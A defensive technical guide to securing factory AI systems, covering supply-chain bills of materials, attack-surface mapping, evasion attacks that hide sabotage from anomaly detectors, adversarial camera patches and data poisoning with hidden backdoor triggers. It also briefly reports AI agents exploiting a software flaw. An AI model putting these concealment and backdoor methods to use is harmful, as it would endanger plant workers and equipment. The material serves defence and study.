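A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets a baseline for software in general. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends additional information for AI. Its list has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary, so a factory that wants this information should require it in the contract.

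Three of the elements are especially useful to a factory. The model's lineage shows which earlier model it came from, so if researchers find a hidden weakness in a public model, the factory can check whether System A descends from it. Dataset provenance records where the training data came from and who processed it. The hash is a short code calculated from the model file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. The factory can calculate the hash on delivery and compare it with the one in the bill. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the supplier calculated the hash, but the check cannot detect earlier tampering.

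Even a complete bill may not show how much autonomy an AI system has. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for this but decided not to include it. The bills for the two versions of System C could therefore look very similar, apart from an entry about data flows, so the factory should ask separately for a list of every command the system can issue. The group also warns that a bill is not sufficient by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Someone at the factory has to do this, or the bill will go unused.

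A small manufacturer may not be able to make a large supplier disclose all this. If so, it can choose another supplier, or treat the component as untrusted and give it fewer connections. A factory that builds its own model has to compile the same information itself, including for any public model it starts from.

### Deployment: is this the system that the team assessed?

Systems change during installation. An integrator may open a remote connection to solve a problem and forget to close it, or get the software running quickly by giving System C's account permission to write to the press controller. That permission would give System C the control that the plant manager refused at the design stage. Before the system goes into use, someone should compare its model version, hash, connections, accounts and permissions with the assessment, and confirm that the hard limits and the fallback work.

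CISA recommends testing first on separate equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware outside production, and only then in production. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance warns that most security tests of a complete control system should not run during production, so the factory may need to schedule them for a planned stoppage. Older plants need more preparation. For example, if nobody has an accurate drawing of the network around the press, the team has to make one before it can assess System B, the press anomaly detector.

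The plant manager then approves the system, approves it with conditions or sends it back. An approval with conditions might let System C draft work orders but not read supplier documents until the team has tested how it handles false instructions. Each condition needs a named person and a deadline, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent once production depends on it.

The approval should also have an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early, such as a new model version, data source, connection or permission. Otherwise the factory may treat a single assessment as valid for the life of the machine. If someone connects System C to a supplier's web portal six months later, outsiders gain a new way to send it text, and the old approval no longer covers the system in use. A new request to let it control the press would go back to the design stage.

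## Finding where an attacker can reach the AI

Before a team can rate the threats to a system, it has to know the system's attack surface, which is every point where an attacker could read from, write to or otherwise influence the system. The team can find these points by following the data from the physical world to the decision and back, asking at each point who can read the data, who can change them, and what a change would affect further along.

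The answers should name accounts and companies, not just departments. "Maintenance" might mean four technicians, a login they all share and the integrator's support desk. The team should also check the permissions on the machines themselves, because drawings go out of date.

### Following a photograph of a brake disc

System A's camera sends each photograph over the network to the edge device, which passes the model's result to the PLC and to an operator's screen. The factory also stores the photographs in its historian. Twice a year, people label a selection of them as sound or defective, and a training computer uses the labelled photographs to produce a new model. That model goes into a model store, and the edge device fetches it from there.

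| Point | Who can usually read | Who can usually write | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or sensor | Maintenance staff, supplier | Anyone who can touch it or change its settings | Every later step, from the next disc on |
| Network | Any device that can intercept unencrypted traffic | Any device that can intercept and alter traffic | Pictures, readings and commands on their way |
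| Historian | Engineers, analysts, cloud services | Data-collection software, administrators | Future training and engineers' analyses |
| Labelling | Labelling staff, sometimes at another firm | The same people | What the next model treats as a defect |
| Training environment | Data scientists, supplier | The same people, and makers of the software they use | Every model trained there |
| Model store | Every edge device that uses it | Anyone allowed to publish a model | Every device that fetches the model |
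| Edge device | Integrator, supplier, maintenance staff | The same people, and the update service | Every decision on that line |
| Operator screen | Operators | Supervisory software, administrators | What people believe and therefore do |
| Controller | Engineers, supervisory software | Engineering computers; on old networks, any connected device | The machine itself, whatever the AI outputs |

The harm a small change can do depends on where the attacker makes it. Altering one picture on the network affects one disc, but making the model on the edge device less sensitive affects 10,000 discs a day. Swapped labels do nothing until the next retraining, perhaps months after the attacker has left. An attacker can also let cracked discs through without touching the AI, by blocking the reject signal on its way to the PLC.

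Read access is also a risk. Competitors may want the factory's secrets, and an attacker who copies the model can work out privately which small changes to a picture would fool it.

Labelling is easy to overlook because it often happens outside the plant. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes how AI agents used a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, to gain full control of the computer running it. An attacker who gained the same control over System A's labelling computer could change what the next model learns.

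### Remote access and cloud connections

A login stolen from the press maker may work on the factory's equipment. The team should find out whether the maker's remote connection is always open, whether it connects only to the press or to a network shared with other machines, and whether the factory can tell which technician used it.

The software that manages remote access can also have flaws. Siemens Industrial Edge Management, for example, lets a company manage many edge devices from one place. Siemens' *Authorization Bypass Vulnerability in Industrial Edge Management* (2026) disclosed in April that an attacker without a login could use its remote connection feature to reach the connected devices. Siemens released fixed versions. According to stack.watch's *Industrial Edge Mgmt IEM Auth Bypass*, the flaw did not affect security features on the devices themselves, such as separate logins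 for each application. If System A's edge device were behind such a connection, its password would be one of the few remaining obstacles, and an attacker could easily get past a default password.

AI also gives plants new reasons to connect to the cloud, for example to retrain models on larger computers. CISA and its partners warn specifically about internet-exposed paths that AI introduces, and prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access back in. They also warn that collecting a plant's data in one place can help an attacker plan more precise damage. The team should check what comes back over each connection. An edge device may open a connection to upload photographs and then use it to download settings or a new model, so a connection drawn as outbound can still give an attacker a way in.

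Gateways carry much of this traffic. *Siemens Fixes SIMATIC IoT2050 Advanced* (gHale, 2026) describes one that links factory-floor equipment with business IT and cloud systems. In August 2026, Siemens disclosed that these gateways, when equipped with Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and services, had an interface that required no login. Anyone who could reach the interface could run programs with full privileges. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on CVSS, the common severity scale for software flaws. Siemens fixed it in version 4.3.4.1.

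The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Siemens IoT2050 Flaw to Plant Remote Command Backdoors* (2026) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 30 October. The security company VulnCheck saw the attempts on decoy systems that it runs to attract attackers. In some attempts, the attackers tried to install software for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In others, they left a way to send commands later. At least one of the programs was for PC-type processors, whereas the IoT2050 has an ARM chip, so the attackers were probably after any exposed copy of Node-RED and not factories in particular. A factory with an exposed gateway is still at risk, because an indiscriminate attacker will find it too.

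### Old protocols, shared computers and open factory floors

Chigullapally and colleagues note that older, isolated control networks lack features such as encryption and intrusion detection, and that attackers can intercept commands or manipulate control logic once such a system joins an ordinary network. Modbus, a 1979 protocol still common in factories, has no authentication in its original form, so a PLC that uses it will accept a properly formed command from any device that can reach it.

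This makes System B, the press anomaly detector, easier to attack than you would expect from its design alone. In the simplified version described earlier, an attacker could silence the alarm by shifting each of the 40 readings by 1 point. If the readings travel over an unauthenticated protocol, an attacker who controls one device in the right place on the network may be able to make all 40 changes from that device. A strong password on System B's computer would not prevent this, because the false readings would arrive through the normal channel.

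Engineering workstations, the computers that staff use to program PLCs and set up cameras, are another weak point. Several people and outside technicians may share one, and it can write to almost everything on the line. Nozomi Networks, a security company, found a weakness of this kind in the setup software for the Cognex IS2000M-120, an industrial camera for jobs such as part inspection. The software kept the camera's backups in a folder that any user of the Windows computer could change. A backup contains the camera's tasks, so an attacker could alter one and wait for an administrator to restore it, without needing access to the camera.

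Physical access needs its own check because a computer cannot easily tell a false scene from a true one. System A's camera stands beside a conveyor that cleaners, temporary workers and visiting technicians walk past. Someone could tilt it a few degrees, mark the lens or move a lamp. On the press, someone could swap two sensor cables or warm a temperature sensor from outside. Encryption would not help, because the data would already be wrong when it was encrypted. These attacks are hard to scale because each one needs a person on site, and a badly tilted camera is easy to spot. The team should still record who can get within arm's reach of each camera and sensor.

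### Updates and models that several plants share

An update service is authorised to change a device, so whoever controls the service can control the model. Accepting only software with a valid digital signature protects a device only if the device trusts the right keys. *Siemens Fixes SIMATIC IPCs* (gHale, 2026) reports that one Siemens industrial PC trusted a key meant for testing. Secure Boot should block unapproved software at start-up, but even with it on, an attacker could have started an operating system signed with the test key.

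A fix may also have to pass through another company before it reaches the factory. In January 2026 Siemens disclosed a flaw, again with a score of 10.0, in devices for its Industrial Edge platform, which runs software beside machines and can host AI models. Some interfaces did not properly check logins, though an attacker first had to learn the identity of a real user, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-40805* (2026). The flaw also affected the kit other companies use to build such devices. Siemens planned no fix for many older version lines of the kit and advised moving to newer ones. A factory with a device from one of those companies may therefore have to wait for its supplier to adopt the new version, test it and pass it on.

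When several plants use the same model, a thief who steals a copy from one can study it to find attacks that work against the others, so every plant depends on the protection at the weakest one. Suppose the brake-disc company has five plants that use the same model, and each has a 5% chance of having a copy stolen this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one plant loses a copy is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

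An attacker who can publish to a shared model store does not need to visit the plants that use it. If five plants each make 10,000 discs a day, one altered model could soon be inspecting 50,000 discs a day. The same risk arises when a supplier sells one model to many customers, and a factory may not know who the other customers are.

### Why ordinary software flaws are often the easier way in

The Cognex camera had nine flaws. One allowed an attacker on the same network to capture a login and reuse it, because the software always encrypted the password with the same key. Another exposed login details during updates to the camera's built-in software. CISA's *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025) lists typical severity scores of around 8 out of 10. Although the camera was still on sale, Cognex planned no patch and advised customers to switch to newer models. Owners who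 can't switch have to isolate the camera from other networks as far as possible.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to the Triton malware, runs AI models and returns their outputs to other programs. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers combined several flaws that looked minor on their own. An error message disclosed an internal detail, and another feature did not check how outsiders used it. An attacker without a login might have been able to take over the server, steal its models, change their outputs and move on to other computers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) gives the main flaw a severity score of 8.1. NVIDIA fixed the problem in version 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported it.

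LogixAI is the most industrial of the three products because it puts predictive models into Rockwell Automation's controllers. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (2025) disclosed that versions 3.00 and 3.01 left a database too open, so an attacker on the internal network could read, and possibly alter, sensitive data. The company found the flaw in routine testing and fixed it in version 3.02. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI* gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 and notes that attackers could not exploit it remotely. Rockwell Automation did not specify which data were exposed, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have changed the predictions.

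Exploiting these flaws can be easier than attacking the model itself. To fool System A with chosen noise, an attacker needs a way to alter its photographs, some knowledge of the model and a change that works on disc after disc. An attacker who takes over the server that runs the model can change its result from "defective" to "sound". This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every disc until someone notices.

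A long list of software flaws in advisories does not prove that attackers prefer them, because companies have an established system for publishing software flaws and nothing comparable for models that are easy to fool. CISA also knew of no attacks that used the Cognex or LogixAI flaws when it published its advisories in September 2025. Ordinary software flaws are still worth fixing early because an update can close one completely, whereas a model's sensitivity to noise chosen to fool it is much harder to remove.

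CVSS base scores reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much control it gives an attacker, but not what the device does, so they don't measure the risk to the factory.

### Using ATLAS and ATT&CK for ICS as checklists

A team that maps possible attacks using only its own knowledge will miss those it has never heard of. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains public catalogues that can help. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and ATT&CK for ICS covers attacks on industrial control systems. Both catalogues group techniques, such as using default passwords, by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or causing damage.

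CISA and its partners recommend ATLAS alongside ATT&CK Enterprise, which deals mainly with ordinary IT. The two suit System C as long as it only handles documents. For systems A and B, the team also needs ATT&CK for ICS because it covers the effects of attacks on the machines.

Suppose an attacker comes in through the press maker's remote connection and feeds System B false readings while a seal leaks. ATT&CK for ICS has entries for remote services and for false reports from equipment. ATLAS covers the next step, working out which readings the model will accept as normal. ATT&CK for ICS then covers the suppressed alarm and the damage to the press, which a team using only ATLAS might miss. If the team used only ATT&CK for ICS, it might assume that the anomaly detector would catch the false readings.

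For each point on its map, the team goes through both catalogues and marks each technique as possible, impossible for a stated reason, or unknown. The unknowns are often the most useful result, because they show where nobody at the factory knows who has access.

The catalogues describe what attackers do, not how a particular plant is wired, so neither can show a forgotten modem in the press cabinet or how many plants share a model. They draw on attacks that people have observed or demonstrated, so a technique may be missing only because it is new. ATT&CK for ICS focuses on control, safety, equipment and production, and it has no obvious place for a cracked disc that leaves the factory while every machine runs normally. That is the worst outcome for System A, so the team has to add it by hand.

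### The map for the brake-disc factory

| System | Entry point | Access needed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: disc inspection | Camera and lighting | A few minutes beside the line | Cracked discs pass or sound ones are rejected |
| A | Edge device | A network connection, plus the default password or an unpatched flaw | Less sensitive model; theft of the model |
| A | Stored photographs and labels | A login at the factory or the labelling firm | The next model accepts a type of crack |
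| A | Shared model store | An account that can publish models | Altered model in every plant that uses it |
| A | Link to the PLC | A device on the line's network | Blocked or false reject signals, with the model untouched |
| B: press anomaly detector | Sensors and cables | Physical access to the press | Hidden fault or false alarms |
| B | Press network | Control of one well-placed device, if the protocol has no authentication | Silenced alarm; direct commands to the press |
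| B | Historian | A login with permission to write | The retrained detector treats a fault as normal |
| B | Press maker's remote connection | A stolen login | Altered detector; altered PLC program |
| C: maintenance assistant | Supplier documents and repair tickets | The ability to edit a document or submit a ticket | False work order |
| C | Assistant's own account | A stolen login or access key | Theft of manuals and repair history; forged drafts |

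The team should examine the press maker's connection first because it reaches both the press and the detector that monitors the press. One stolen login could be enough to cause a fault and hide it. If that login can also change the PLC's program, an attacker could remove a hard limit stored there. Before relying on any hard limit, the team should check who can edit it.

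## Attacks on what the AI sees while it runs

Several entry points on that map let an attacker change what a model receives without altering the model, which is called evasion. Because the model is still the one the factory approved, the hash of System A's model file would still match while someone fed the system doctored photographs.

### The most harmful change within a budget

Researchers usually treat evasion as an optimisation problem. A model *f* receives an input *x*, and the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm within a budget ε:

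maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the correct answer, *L* measures how wrong the model's output is, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. For a photograph, ε often limits how much any one pixel's value may change, so that people don't notice the alteration.

An attacker's methods depend largely on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, so they can calculate which way to change every input, make a small change, and repeat. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals, so they have to either send the model test inputs or attack a substitute and hope the same change fools the real model. A grey-box attacker knows some of the details.

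In a plant, the attacker faces two more constraints. First, someone who has taken over a single PLC can falsify only the readings that pass through it, so δ must be zero for every other sensor. Second, the altered readings must be physically possible together. For example, a pump that is off cannot deliver 20 litres a minute. However, each change can be large, because nobody inspects 40 sensor curves the way people look at a photograph. Industrial studies therefore often measure the budget by the number of sensors altered.

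### A tank that overflows without an alarm

Many industrial anomaly detectors learn how a process normally behaves and compare each reading with a prediction. The difference is called the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the residual, often summed or averaged over time, passes a threshold.

Water flows into a tank with a base of 2 square metres at 0.10 cubic metres a minute and out at 0.06, so the level rises by (0.10 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.02 metres a minute. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow freezes the level reading at its starting value. The detector calculates the expected level from the flow readings and raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between that level and the reading, passes 0.05 metres. The residual grows by 0.02 metres a minute, so it passes the threshold after two and a half minutes.

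Now the attacker also falsifies the outflow reading to show 0.10. Inflow and outflow appear equal, so the predicted level stays constant and the residual is zero. If the rim is half a metre above the starting level, the tank overflows after 25 minutes and no alarm sounds.

A float switch near the tank's rim, wired directly to a relay that closes the inlet, would prevent an overflow because its signal takes a different path from the readings the attacker controls. A third sensor on the same unauthenticated network would help much less, since an attacker who can falsify two readings there can probably falsify three.

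### Water plants as test beds

*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of deception on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant. The data include physical attacks such as making a tank run dry. The detector was a neural network that predicted the next reading from earlier ones. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of how the plant behaves.

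With 12 flow and level sensors, the detector detected 24 of 34 attacks. False readings hid 23 of those 24, and the attacker had to control only 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, for 26 signals in all, it detected 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of them by controlling 3.74 signals on average. The attacker had to control more sensors to hide attacks that disturbed many signals. With the 12-sensor detector, attacks that set off alarms on six or more sensors required 5.63 false sensors on average, and the rest required 1.4.

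These results are for an unusually well-informed attacker. Zizzo and colleagues also trained a second detector of the same design on the same data, then fed it the false readings they had prepared for the first. Only 18 of the 23 deceptions still worked with 12 sensors, and only 15 of the 27 with 26 signals.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) examines how much an attacker could do with less knowledge. The paper's detector reconstructs all current readings from what it has learned about normal operation, then averages the squared differences between the actual and reconstructed readings. Its threshold is the level that 99.5% of normal training data stay below. With one reading a second, this threshold alone would produce about 430 false alarms a day, so the detector also averages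 over the last minute.

On data from WADI, a water-distribution test bed, the detector flagged 68% of attack readings. A white-box attacker who falsified the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors reduced this to 12%, and a black-box attacker who controlled the sensors of one PLC reduced it to 36%. The black-box attacker listened to normal traffic and then trained a neural network to make suspicious readings look normal, without querying the detector.

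Replaying old sensor recordings worked well only for an attacker who controlled almost all the sensors. In a simulated water network with 43 sensors, replaying all of them reduced the detector's recall from 0.60 to zero. Replaying fewer than 40 raised more alarms than replaying none, because the old readings contradicted the current ones from the other sensors.

In a live trial on WADI, the researchers manipulated pumps and valves in five ways. The detector caught four of the manipulations when the sensor readings were left unaltered, and none when the readings were falsified to hide them. The researchers only simulated the falsification, and they applied it to every sensor. The trial therefore showed that an attacker could calculate false values quickly enough, but it did not show that an attacker could get them into the network.

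It also matters whether the false readings reach the controller. In Zizzo and Erba's attacks, only the detector received them, and the controllers kept working with true values. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) considers an attacker whose false readings reach both, so the same numbers must make the controller do damage and also look normal to the detector. According to Zizzo and colleagues, that study found no effective attack, even for someone who knew the detector and all future readings. A factory can take advantage of this by feeding System B from the signals that the press controller uses, not from a copy that has crossed the plant network. The benefit disappears if the attacker takes over the controller itself, as Stuxnet did.

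A power-grid experiment is harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) altered recorded attack data from a small electrical test bed. Their grey-box attacker had the data but didn't know the model. They tested two common kinds of detector and measured F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. They report that F1 fell by up to 16 percentage points for a random forest and 20 for a decision tree. But the scores they print for the random forest fall by only 10 points, from 0.67 to 0.57, and most versions of the attack improved its score. They also changed the recorded values directly, without checking that the altered values were physically possible.

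Most of this research concerns intrusion detectors, and much of it uses the same few data sets. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes SWaT as a widely used benchmark. Water levels change over minutes, whereas a hydraulic press completes a stroke in seconds, so the figure of 3 sensors out of 12 can't be assumed to apply to System B. Some research covers models closer to factory maintenance. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, describes attacks on predictive maintenance and on soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity nobody measures directly. In one of these attacks, the false curves were also meant to deceive the human operators.

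### Changing the timing instead of the values

Some newer attacks leave every reading intact and change only when messages arrive. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing rig with Siemens controllers and trained two cooperating AI agents to delay its control messages. One agent chose when to act and for how long, and the other chose which messages to hold back. The delays were meant to slowly wear out valves and spoil the mixture without alerting five kinds of neural-network detector. The researchers trained the agents in a simulation before trying them on the rig.

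| Attack | Share of attack data that the detectors caught |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 84% to 99% |
| Slow attack, black-box | 69% to 70% |
| Slow attack, grey-box | 28% to 37% |
| Slow attack, white-box | 0.1% or less |

The black-box figure looks better than it is, because about half of the detectors' alarms in that test were false. In tuning runs, the settings the researchers chose made the valves and pumps work 7.9% more often and cut throughput by 4.1%.

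Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are hard to tell from ordinary variation. They consider fast motion and safety loops harder targets, since a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable. They did not test detectors based on physical rules, which is a significant gap because a late valve affects the tank level, and such detectors could pick that up.

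An attacker can also evade a detector that monitors network traffic by shifting the timing of messages. Such detectors often count messages in fixed windows of time. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when it counts more than 20 messages in a 10-second window, and an attack sends 24 in the last 2 seconds of a window. If the attacker delays the last six until the next window begins, the detector counts 18 and then 6, and raises no alarm. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) tested this idea on two industrial data sets in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*. Shifting the timing weakened detection of attacks that send many messages and hardly affected detection of the others. An attack that repeatedly queried the detector succeeded more often, but queries can expose the attacker, and shifting the timing doesn't require any.

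A plant may also combine several models, and an attacker can mislead them one after another. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a system as a set of states, such as "moving" or "stopped". In each state, the attacker has some chance of forcing the next action; otherwise the system continues as normal. The method calculates the attacker's best move in every state.

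An attacker may do better to start with a harder deception if the next one is then more likely to work. Suppose there are two ways to stop a robot cell, each requiring two deceptions. On the first route, the deceptions have success rates of 80% and 10%, which gives 8% overall. On the second, the rates are 40% and 50%, which gives 20%. A factory that tested only the first step would protect the camera on the first route, even though the second route is more likely to succeed. The paper is work in progress, uses a self-driving car as its example, and includes no experiment on a real plant.

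### Inspection cameras

Attacks on cameras are either digital, where the attacker changes the image file, or physical, where the attacker changes the scene. Digital attacks are much more reliable. The attack described earlier, which made defect detectors rank almost every flawed item below the sound ones, was digital and white-box.

Those detectors needed many photographs for training. Newer ones need only a handful of pictures of good parts, which suits factories that often change products. They cut each picture into small patches, use a large pretrained image model to describe each patch in numbers, and store the descriptions. A patch in a new photograph counts as suspicious if its description is far from every stored description. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) found that these detectors are vulnerable too. On a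 standard set of industrial images, changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 reversed the ranking of sound and defective items.

To use such an attack on System A, someone would have to alter each photograph between the camera and the model. Anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to attack, so a digital test is better evidence of the model's weaknesses than of the risk to the factory.

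A physical attack needs no login, but it has to work despite printing, glare and changes of angle. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an early method that allowed for such variations when designing its patterns and succeeded more than 80% of the time in field tests. Attacks still tend to succeed less often in the physical world than on a computer. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on 1:18 scale-model vehicles fooled three families of vision model 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

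A factory camera is in some ways an easier target than a car's camera because its angle, distance and lighting hardly change. Kim and colleagues report that one research group used transparent stickers to attack image recognition for industrial automation, and later adapted their placement to fixed camera angles. Putting a sticker on every disc would be impractical at 10,000 discs a day. Changes to the camera's surroundings are more worrying, because anything that stays in view affects every picture. Cleaning the lens and comparing the background with a reference photograph at the start of each shift would catch many such changes.

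### Vision-guided robots

A robot that relies on a camera can injure someone if it misinterprets what the camera shows. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment that tested physical patches against collaborative robots, which work close to people, and demonstrated direct safety risks. In another experiment, attackers used a robot's obstacle avoidance to steer it to a place they chose. The avoidance function worked as designed, so a more accurate camera model might not have prevented the attack.

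*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes shirts and trousers with a printed pattern that can hide the wearer from a model watching through a camera. The pattern defeated several defences against such attacks. Actors turned in circles in front of a camera, and the researchers counted the attack as successful whenever the model failed to mark the person with reasonable confidence. The test was small, with only two actors of similar age and height. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists attacks that require no printing, in which the attacker projects patterns or laser light onto traffic signs.

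These tests concern what a camera model recognises. A safety-rated laser scanner that stops the robot when anything comes within a metre does not need to recognise a person, so an attacker cannot defeat it with a printed pattern that fools the camera model.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. In its usual form, the developer searches for the most harmful change to each example and then adjusts the model to get that changed example right:

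minimise over the model: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Training on altered data greatly reduced the digit reader's errors in the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. It also helped on the electrical test bed, where Anthi and colleagues moved a fifth of their altered data into the training set. But they tested the retrained detectors with the same attack method, and a different one might still have worked.

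Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to detectors that learn only from normal operation, because the defender has no examples of attacks to alter. This is a problem for System B, but it can be overcome. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) does so for images by distorting pictures of sound parts and using them as examples of defective ones. It is harder to convincingly fake the readings that a leaking seal would produce across 40 sensors than to fake a scratch in a picture.

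The trained model runs as fast as before, but training takes longer, roughly 11 times as long if the search for each harmful change takes 10 steps. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also often falls. For System A, each percentage point of accuracy lost means 100 more wrong decisions a day.

Khan and Krawczyk retrain only a small correction network and leave the large image model unchanged. They also score several copies of each photograph, each shifted by a few pixels, and take the median score, because a shift breaks up an attack pattern made for one exact position. With four reference photographs, their defence recovered about 27 points of AUC under attack and lowered AUC on clean images by no more than about 3 points. A 3-point drop means that the detector ranks the sound part as worse in 3 more of every 100 pairs of one sound and one defective part. Each shifted copy must go through the image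 model, so five copies take about five times as long on the same hardware.

### Certified smoothing

Random noise does little good in training, but it can produce a mathematical guarantee if the developer uses it differently. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of each input, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer comes up with probability *p* above one half, no change shorter than the radius *R* can alter the result:

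*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* extends its defect detector to provide guarantees for changes measured this way.

If brightness in System A runs from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius *R* is 0.58. A change spread evenly over a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels reaches that length when each pixel changes by 0.58 / 512, or about 0.3 of a step on a brightness scale of 255 steps. An attack that changes every pixel by 2 steps has a length of 4.0, seven times the guaranteed radius. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each by 0.5 has a length of 25.

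The method also loses detail and takes time. Noise with σ = 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, enough to hide a hairline crack. If the system makes 1,000 copies and the model takes 5 milliseconds for each, every disc takes 5 seconds to check, on a line that produces one every 8.6 seconds (10,000 a day, running around the clock). The guarantee holds, but for fine defects in large photographs it covers too little to justify the lost detail and added time. The method is better suited to models with fewer inputs, such as one that reads a few dozen sensors, though the guarantee still doesn't cover an attacker who can set a reading to any value.

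### Physics checks and independent sensors

A physics check tests whether readings are consistent with each other, such as whether the tank's level matches its flows. It adds almost no computing time and doesn't change the AI model's accuracy. Similar rule-based checkers caught most of the attacks in the water-treatment experiment mentioned earlier. But attackers can adapt. Kim and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker first runs false readings through a rule checker and uses only those that pass.

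Lowering the threshold of a physics check makes it detect attacks sooner but raises the risk of false alarms. Halving the tank's threshold to 0.025 metres would cut the time to an alarm from 2.5 minutes to 1.25, but real flow meters are never exact. If each is off by 1% and the errors add rather than cancel, the calculated level drifts by 0.0008 metres a minute and reaches even the original threshold of 0.05 metres after about an hour without an attack.

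To avoid that false alarm, the detector could restart its calculation from the reported level every hour. An attacker could then hide a rise of almost 0.05 metres each hour, or more than a metre in a day. The float switch doesn't have this problem because it responds to the water itself.

A second model helps to the extent that changes made to fool the first don't also fool the second. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign designed to fool one vision model. That model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but another model using the same camera still detected it, and the disagreement revealed the attack. But an attacker who knows about both models can try to fool both, and most of Zizzo's deceptions also worked on a newly trained detector of the same design. Agreement between two copies of one supplier's model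 is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Agreement between a camera and an eddy-current probe, which finds cracks by their effect on an electric current in the metal, is stronger evidence because the two have far less in common.

Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attacks, but would somewhat hinder normal operations. Like encryption, authentication would not help against tampering with the sensor itself, and many older devices don't support it. For the press, a factory could start by protecting the few readings that matter most. With three pressure sensors on separate cables, the PLC can use the middle value, so an attacker who controls one sensor cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. If the true pressure is 200 bar and the sensors report 199, 201 and a falsified 150, the PLC uses 199. The factory has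 to pay for two more sensors and their calibration, and staff have to investigate when one sensor disagrees with the others.

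## Tampering with and stealing training data and models

In evasion, an attacker has to keep altering inputs for as long as the deception lasts. An attacker who tampers with a stored model or its training data may need access only once, because the factory then installs the altered model and runs it every day. Theft may also require access only once, and changing the passwords afterwards doesn't recover the stolen copy.

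### Degradation and hidden triggers

Data poisoning can make a model worse in general or make it fail in response to a specific trigger. If an attacker gets into System A's labelling computer and relabels 300 photographs of cracked discs as sound, the next model will probably miss more cracks, and someone may notice because its test results are worse.

Alternatively, the attacker adds a small dark dot to those 300 photographs and leaves all other cracked discs correctly labelled. The model can then learn that a dot means a sound disc. It still rejects cracked discs without a dot, so its test results look normal, but it passes cracked discs that have one. The dot is a hidden trigger, and a model that responds to it has a backdoor. The attacker can choose when the model fails, but someone has to put dots on real discs or into the photographs later, which swapping labels alone does not require.

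*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on a model that predicts how long an aircraft engine will last and identifies its faults. Four imaginary operators each held part of a set of simulated engine data from NASA and trained the model together through federated learning. Each operator trained on its own data and sent only the resulting model weights to a server, which combined them. When one operator sent a greatly exaggerated update, the predictions became obviously bad. When it instead planted a trigger made of particular sensor values, the trigger hid faults 94.9% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary data did not measurably change.

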